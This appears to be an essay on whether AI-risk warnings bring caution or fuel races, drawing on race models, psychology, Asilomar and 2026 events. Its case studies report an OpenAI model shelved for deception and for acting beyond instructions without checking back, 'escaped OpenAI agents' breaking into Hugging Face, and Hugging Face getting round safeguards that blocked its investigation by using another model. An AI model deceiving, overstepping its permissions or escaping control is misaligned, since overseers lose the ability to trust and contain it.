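A laboratory with no outside reward for issuing warnings will issue one only if it expects the resulting repairs to outweigh the harm from a faster competitor. Its warnings therefore make an accident less likely, even though they sometimes provoke a race. A moderate reward reduces the risk further by drawing out warnings that laboratories would have kept to themselves. A large reward makes warnings so common, and the competitor so quick to react, that the chance of an accident rises.

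This makes the worry about warnings that sell more precise. Some commercial benefit may encourage useful warnings, but too much could reward a developer for issuing warnings that do more harm than good. The figures are invented, however, and they depend on the competitor learning about the laboratory's progress only from the warning. Real competitors already learn a great deal from benchmark scores, products and gossip, so warnings should speed them up less.

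### Two laboratories with private warning systems

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), considers warnings between two laboratories competing to build advanced AI. Each has its own early warning system, meaning internal tests that may detect a coming danger, and neither can see the other's results. Each must decide whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

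The main result is that both laboratories wait until the risk is too high before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would cost each laboratory 100 and a safety project costs 10. A laboratory with no competitor should act once it puts the chance of disaster above 10%, if the project would remove the danger entirely.

If a competitor keeps racing, a laboratory that stops to do the safety work also loses a market position worth 30, and its project removes only half the danger because the competitor's AI is still unsafe. The laboratory gains from acting only if halving the risk saves it more than 40, which requires a chance of disaster above 80%. If both warning systems put the chance at 25%, neither laboratory acts, even though both would be better off if both did, because each would give up 10 to remove an expected loss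 of 25.

The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its current state after conditions change. Here, the laboratories keep racing even after the evidence weighs against it.

Even when a laboratory shares its evidence, a competitor has reason to suspect exaggeration, because the laboratory benefits if the competitor slows down. The laboratory may also show only its most alarming results to make its warning sound serious, which makes even a true warning look like manipulation.

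Suppose, again with invented figures, that an alarming result appears in 60% of tests on a dangerous AI and in 10% of tests on a harmless one. A competitor that initially thinks there is a 20% chance the AI is dangerous, and sees an alarming result from one test chosen at random, should raise that estimate to 60%. But if it suspects that the laboratory ran ten independent tests and passed on only the worst result, it should go no higher than about 28%, even though the result is genuine, because ten tests on a harmless AI would produce at least one alarming result 65% of the time.

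The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the competitor is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. But the competitors best able to check a warning about a new capability are usually also the ones best able to copy it. A distant competitor or a government without its own testers is less likely to copy the capability soon, but has to take the warning on trust.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt every competitor. In this model, even a limited disaster, which some people hope would shock the world into caution, would barely slow the race unless it led to new rules, such as legal liability for harm. It would speed up the race if each competitor thought itself safer than the others.

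Suppose a laboratory thinks its own AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its competitor's AI an 8% chance. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the laboratory's expected loss is 3 higher if the competitor wins. If a warning convinces the laboratory that the loss would be 1,000, the difference is 30, and it has ten times as much reason to win. Szilard reasoned the same way about a German bomb, as did Altman in his email about Google. This reasoning fails if the warning makes a laboratory doubt its own safety as much as its competitor's.

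Falling behind also led people to take more risks in a simple race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs played competing companies for an average of ten rounds. In each round a player could develop technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. A warning that reveals a competitor's lead could likewise push a company to take more risks, although executives have lawyers, regulators and far more to lose than someone playing a short game.

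### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic cut evidence from METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and said it did so to keep a published warning from speeding up its competitors. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

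Anthropic had handled an earlier report differently. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, though it relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Such evidence would not have helped a competitor much, so Anthropic had less reason to hide it.

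The November redactions could prevent some kinds of copying but not others. A competitor that reads the published assessment still learns that a leading laboratory has roughly doubled its pace with AI's help, and may fear being left behind. But it does not learn which tools or methods produced the speedup, so it has to find them itself. Those details would probably save a competitor the most time, since leading developers already use AI in their research and hardly need proof that it can help.

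Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep this evidence from its competitors, because knowing how to do research faster is valuable. Redactions made purely for safety would look much the same as redactions made to protect a lead. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories are the most reluctant to publish, whichever motive they have.

Secrecy can also keep a mistake from being discovered. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who announced in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, and that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. This also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, and when other laboratories obtained samples, their tests contradicted the claim about the antitoxins.

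METR's access to Anthropic's data reduces that danger, because an outsider saw the evidence and could say what it implied. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competitors that agree to slow down, mentions evaluators of this kind, placed inside a laboratory to track its research. In the model, a competitor that secretly returns to full speed gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the agreed pace is half speed and the others take six months to notice, it gains a three-month lead. An evaluator inside the laboratory could notice sooner without revealing the methods that competitors would want to copy.

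## When warnings bring caution, and how their design changes the result

Psychologists have mostly tested frightening messages on ordinary people rather than on unusual audiences such as terrorists, rival laboratories and heroin users. The messages urge people to get vaccinated, drive more slowly or quit smoking, and on average they make people somewhat more careful. Scientists have also frightened one another into stopping dangerous work. The effects of AI warnings in 2026 are harder to judge, because governments and companies took several cautious steps that they might have taken anyway.

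### Do frightening messages work?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to avoid it. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average recipient ended up closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

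Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none. The messages worked better when they described a serious danger, told people they were personally at risk, and recommended something people could do once instead of repeatedly. They also worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective and within their power.

These results are good evidence that frightening people doesn't usually make them reckless. But an average can hide a minority who react the other way, such as the drug users who seek out the batch an overdose alert warns about. Most of the messages, like cigarette labels, also described nothing their audience might want.

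*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the psychologist Gerjo Kok and his colleagues argue that they work only in very rare cases and mostly make people defensive.

The two sides disagree partly because they count different experiments. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy. Very few qualified, and in those a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people were confident that they could do something about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more experiments, but many of them measured only attitudes or intentions.

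Evidence about behaviour is scarce in newer research too. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

### Giving frightened people something to do

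The most widely used explanation of these results is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

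People try to reduce the danger if they think they can act. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or turn against the person who warned them. *Appeal to fear in health care* notes that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had described similar reactions in 1953, including rejecting the arguments and forgetting the message.

The model suggests that a warning like the one about Claude Mythos Preview will affect its audiences differently. A company that runs its own servers can install updates and check its logs, but a person who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years can do almost nothing about it alone. The model therefore predicts that many of them will stop listening or become angry with the speaker.

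A warning may increase sales when a powerful model is the only defence a frightened bank hears about, because the bank will try to get one. If the same warning comes with a list of free precautions, the bank has other ways to act on its fear. No experiment appears to have tested this with AI buyers, but *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites a similar argument from psychology, that fear by itself does not determine whether people will sell their shares, listen to the weather forecast or run.

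An experiment on computer security suggests that a warning must also be noticeable. In *When information security depends on font size*, researchers divided nearly 1,500 people into five groups and varied how prominent and threatening the warnings were. People who saw a prominent, threatening warning were more afraid and more willing to protect themselves than those who saw an inconspicuous, mild one. The differences were fairly small, and the researchers measured intentions rather than behavior. Those who saw the inconspicuous warning scored slightly lower than those who saw no fear appeal at all, though chance could explain that gap.

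Messages can also encourage caution by describing the benefits of acting instead of the danger. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a combined analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people better than messages about the consequences of failing to prevent it. A security agency could likewise tell companies how many break-ins they would prevent by updating promptly, without describing the attacker's skill.

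### Asilomar

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other laboratories could soon join DNA from different species, producing what biologists call recombinant DNA.

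In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. They named the ones that worried them most, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses, new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous kinds. For riskier work, they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned these recommendations into rules for every laboratory it funded.

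The alarm almost certainly caused the restraint. Laboratories stopped the named experiments after the letter, resumed them after the meeting, and spent money on containment that they would otherwise have saved. It helped that the letter asked for something specific and temporary, that its readers knew one another, and that the NIH could cut off the funding of anyone who broke the rules. A lawyer's talk at Asilomar about the damages scientists might have to pay also made attendees take the matter more seriously.

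The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but the rules did not affect the Soviet Union, which had already begun a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The alarm did not put investors off either. When Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with recombinant DNA, offered its shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $88 within an hour.

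The danger turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. A warning can bring caution and still be mistaken, in which case the caution is a drawback.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss such a bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

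In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Science, 2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support such work. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The scientists thought that building such an organism was at least ten years away.

Some of the signatories had been working towards a mirror cell, including Adamala, who gave up the project. That is direct evidence that concern about the danger changed what someone did. However, these scientists changed their minds in private discussions before the article appeared. The public call informed people outside those discussions of their decision, and its effect on them is harder to measure.

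The call also told would-be terrorists about a weapon that few of them had probably considered. The signatories could accept this attention hazard more easily because the weapon did not exist and would take experts years to build. They also limited their request by not asking chemists to stop making mirror-image versions of single molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

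AI developers would have to give up far more. Nobody sold mirror bacteria, and only a handful of laboratories could have tried to make them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on releasing stronger models every few months.

### OpenAI shelves a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

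By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that people expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month, so customers could still buy a strong OpenAI model, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests, so the warning that mattered most may have been an internal one from its safety staff. Public alarm could still have made a release more embarrassing. Jacob Coxon had attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned from Anthropic 20 days before the decision, and Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council five days before it that OpenAI had slowed its development in the past and would do so again. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced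 the decision, which was voluntary and constrained only OpenAI.

The news was also a poor advertisement. OpenAI was confirming a report that the Wall Street Journal had published earlier that day, rather than announcing that it had a model too powerful to sell. The reasons it gave were faults that a customer would want to avoid.

### What governments did

Altman was speaking beside Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the Security Council on September 23, where they said that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China announced the next day that it had held its first dialogue on AI with the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week, said that the US had proposed a system for the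 two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Amodei had asked the Security Council for something similar, but officials had already arranged the talks, so his speech can hardly have caused them. Earlier warnings may have contributed to them. President Trump publicly rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he wanted to leave things as they were.

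The US and Chinese governments discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Neither army has to change anything if there is no way to check compliance.

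AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips that week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Here the danger of AI was a reason to restrict a rival and to keep building at home.

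Anthropic's warnings also attracted attention in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. The warnings seem to have prompted his call, though he would already have known that hackers are dangerous.

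*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that leading AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals people did not intend, and that human survival could be at risk. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

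American companies' alarms probably influenced the timing and tone of the Qiushi essay more than its substance. China's internet regulator had described a future loss of control over AI in a September 2024 safety framework, and it strengthened the passage a year later. The essay also blames unnamed countries for export controls and for treating AI as a security matter, so its warning supports a case Beijing was already making. The essay imposes no rules. The regulator's May 2026 guidelines have more practical force, because they direct developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and leave final decisions to users.

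The United Nations followed a similar course. On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). A UN scientific panel had warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in July the UN held its first global dialogue on governing AI (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026)). His call therefore grew out of a process the UN had already started, partly in response to scientists' warnings.

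Guterres cannot compel any company or country to act. The Barbados summit declaration shows how a warning about AI can become a request for more AI. It urged governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in poorer countries. Those countries have good reason to want this, since they would otherwise bear AI's risks without its benefits.

### The public and the largest companies

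Most American adults think AI is moving too fast. The table compares three polls from 2026, using figures from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
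| Pew | February, before the Mythos announcement | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May, a month after it | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February, which suggests that the Mythos warning and Coxon's resignation did not alarm many people who were previously calm. The polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew also recorded a "not sure" answer, which 16% of people gave. Leaving those people out would raise Pew's figure to 75%, and the comparison would still show no increase. The warnings may have stopped concern from fading, but the polls can't show whether they did.

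Some of the concern is about work rather than dangerous capabilities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Public concern had not led to a federal law restricting advanced AI by early December, although 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Business use also kept growing. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, it rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to census figures in *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

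Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether they acknowledged the risks of AI. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities, which experts had ranked among the most severe risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

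This suggests that years of warnings about dangerous capabilities had barely affected what large companies told the public. The study does not show how companies responded to the alarms of 2026, because the researchers collected almost all the documents in January and February. The sample leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the companies. Companies may also be managing risks they don't mention, and mentioning a risk doesn't mean a company has acted on it.

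### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

For decades, people who find security flaws in software have had to work out how to warn others safely. If they announce a flaw at once, criminals can use it before anyone has a fix. If they tell only the software's maker, the company may do nothing, since customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain. In the 1990s many researchers published flaws immediately because companies had ignored their private reports.

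Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a deadline for publishing it. Keeping the flaw private at first protects users, while the deadline prevents the maker from keeping it quiet forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a repair in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that people can install it, and then publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

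Anthropic followed much of this procedure with the flaws that Mythos Preview found, withholding details of those maintainers had not yet repaired. But someone who finds a flaw can reveal too much without giving any details. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers secretly prepared repairs and released them together that July, and Kaminsky asked others not to speculate about the flaw until August. Knowing that the flaw existed was enough for another researcher to work it out and publish a guess within two weeks, and attack code soon followed.

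Warning about a dangerous model is harder because no maker can fix the danger. A model that can hack threatens thousands of programs at once, and other developers will soon have similar models. The developer issuing the warning also made the model, so it would be setting its own deadline. An outside body, such as a government tester, would have to set the publication date and stick to it.

People who find a software flaw decide whom to tell by asking who can do something about it, and an AI developer can do the same when it finds a dangerous capability.

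| Audience | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of affected software | Repair the flaw | Exactly how it works |
| Government testers | Check the claim | Test results, and access to the model |
| Companies that run the software | Install updates and watch for break-ins | Which products to update, and by when |
| Customers who use the model | Limit what it may do unsupervised | Its known faults |
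| The public | Object, vote or stop using it | What the danger is, who checked it and what the developer decided |

None of the public audiences in the table needs to know how many expert puzzles the model solved or how far it leads its rivals, which are the details that interest buyers and competitors most. A developer could give these details to testers and publish only the testers' conclusion. The warning would then be a weaker advertisement, but it would still advertise the model, because a confirmed danger suggests a capable model.

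Warning governments can also create risks. Since 2021 Chinese law has required software makers to report newly discovered flaws to the authorities within 48 hours. The state could use these reports to attack others before the flaws are fixed, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that it might be doing so. According to the Qiushi essay, countries' incompatible rules for reporting flaws delayed the response in 2026, when flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries. Both problems would get worse if developers had to warn every government about dangerous models under different rules.

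### Who should speak, and what they should ask for

How a warning is received can depend on who gives it. A Straits Times headline reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had called Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic. But Xi's language in September was close to that of speakers at the Security Council, who included Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister. A Chinese official can agree with a scientist or an allied government without helping an American company.

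A speaker with nothing to sell also removes the suspicion that the warning is a sales pitch. But they may know less about the model unless the developer lets them examine it. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed-up, the warning came from an organisation separate from the company that profits, though METR still depended on Anthropic for access and left out the evidence that the company wanted to protect.

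A warning should include a request for something the audience can do and would not otherwise do. The 1974 letter asked scientists to postpone named experiments, and Adamala and colleagues asked them not to build one kind of organism. "Governments must act" is too vague for anyone to know whether governments have complied. Speakers can also avoid needlessly forceful wording, which tends to make people feel their freedom is threatened.

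Saeri and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report on a standard list of AI risks and how they are addressing each one. As evidence that reporting can change behaviour, they note that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Requiring AI risk reports would also make warnings routine, so buyers could infer less from them about which developer is ahead.

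Asking defenders to use AI is more awkward, because the advice may be sound and also increase sales. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use American models to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese model that anyone can download. A developer that recommends AI for defence could name free and competing models alongside its own.

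### What quiet costs

A confidential warning avoids most promotional effects because few people hear it, but that also means few people can check it. When the only experts who have seen the evidence work for the developer or its chosen partners, mistakes and exaggerations can go uncorrected. The US government's June order against Anthropic's models began with a finding that outsiders could not examine, and Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how serious it was.

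Quiet warnings also favour the organisations chosen to receive them. In 2017 researchers told Intel about two serious flaws in its processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. Intel told some large customers, including Chinese companies, but American cybersecurity officials learned about the flaws from the news in January 2018. Smaller cloud companies also had to start their repairs after the flaws became public. Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview likewise left thousands of businesses without the model, including some that were as exposed as the partners.

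Secrecy also denies the public the chance to object. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and kept its test results confidential, customers could not have weighed the model's deception against its usefulness, and voters could not have asked why a company was allowed to make that choice alone. The public learned about the cancelled release because somebody told a newspaper. Secrecy is fragile when it depends on nobody talking, and people who learn of a danger from a leak may reasonably wonder what else they have not been told.

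Public argument can lead to safeguards rather than a ban. In 1976 Harvard University planned a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected that nobody had asked the residents. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local people, most without scientific training, to consider the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and the city made these safeguards law in 1977.
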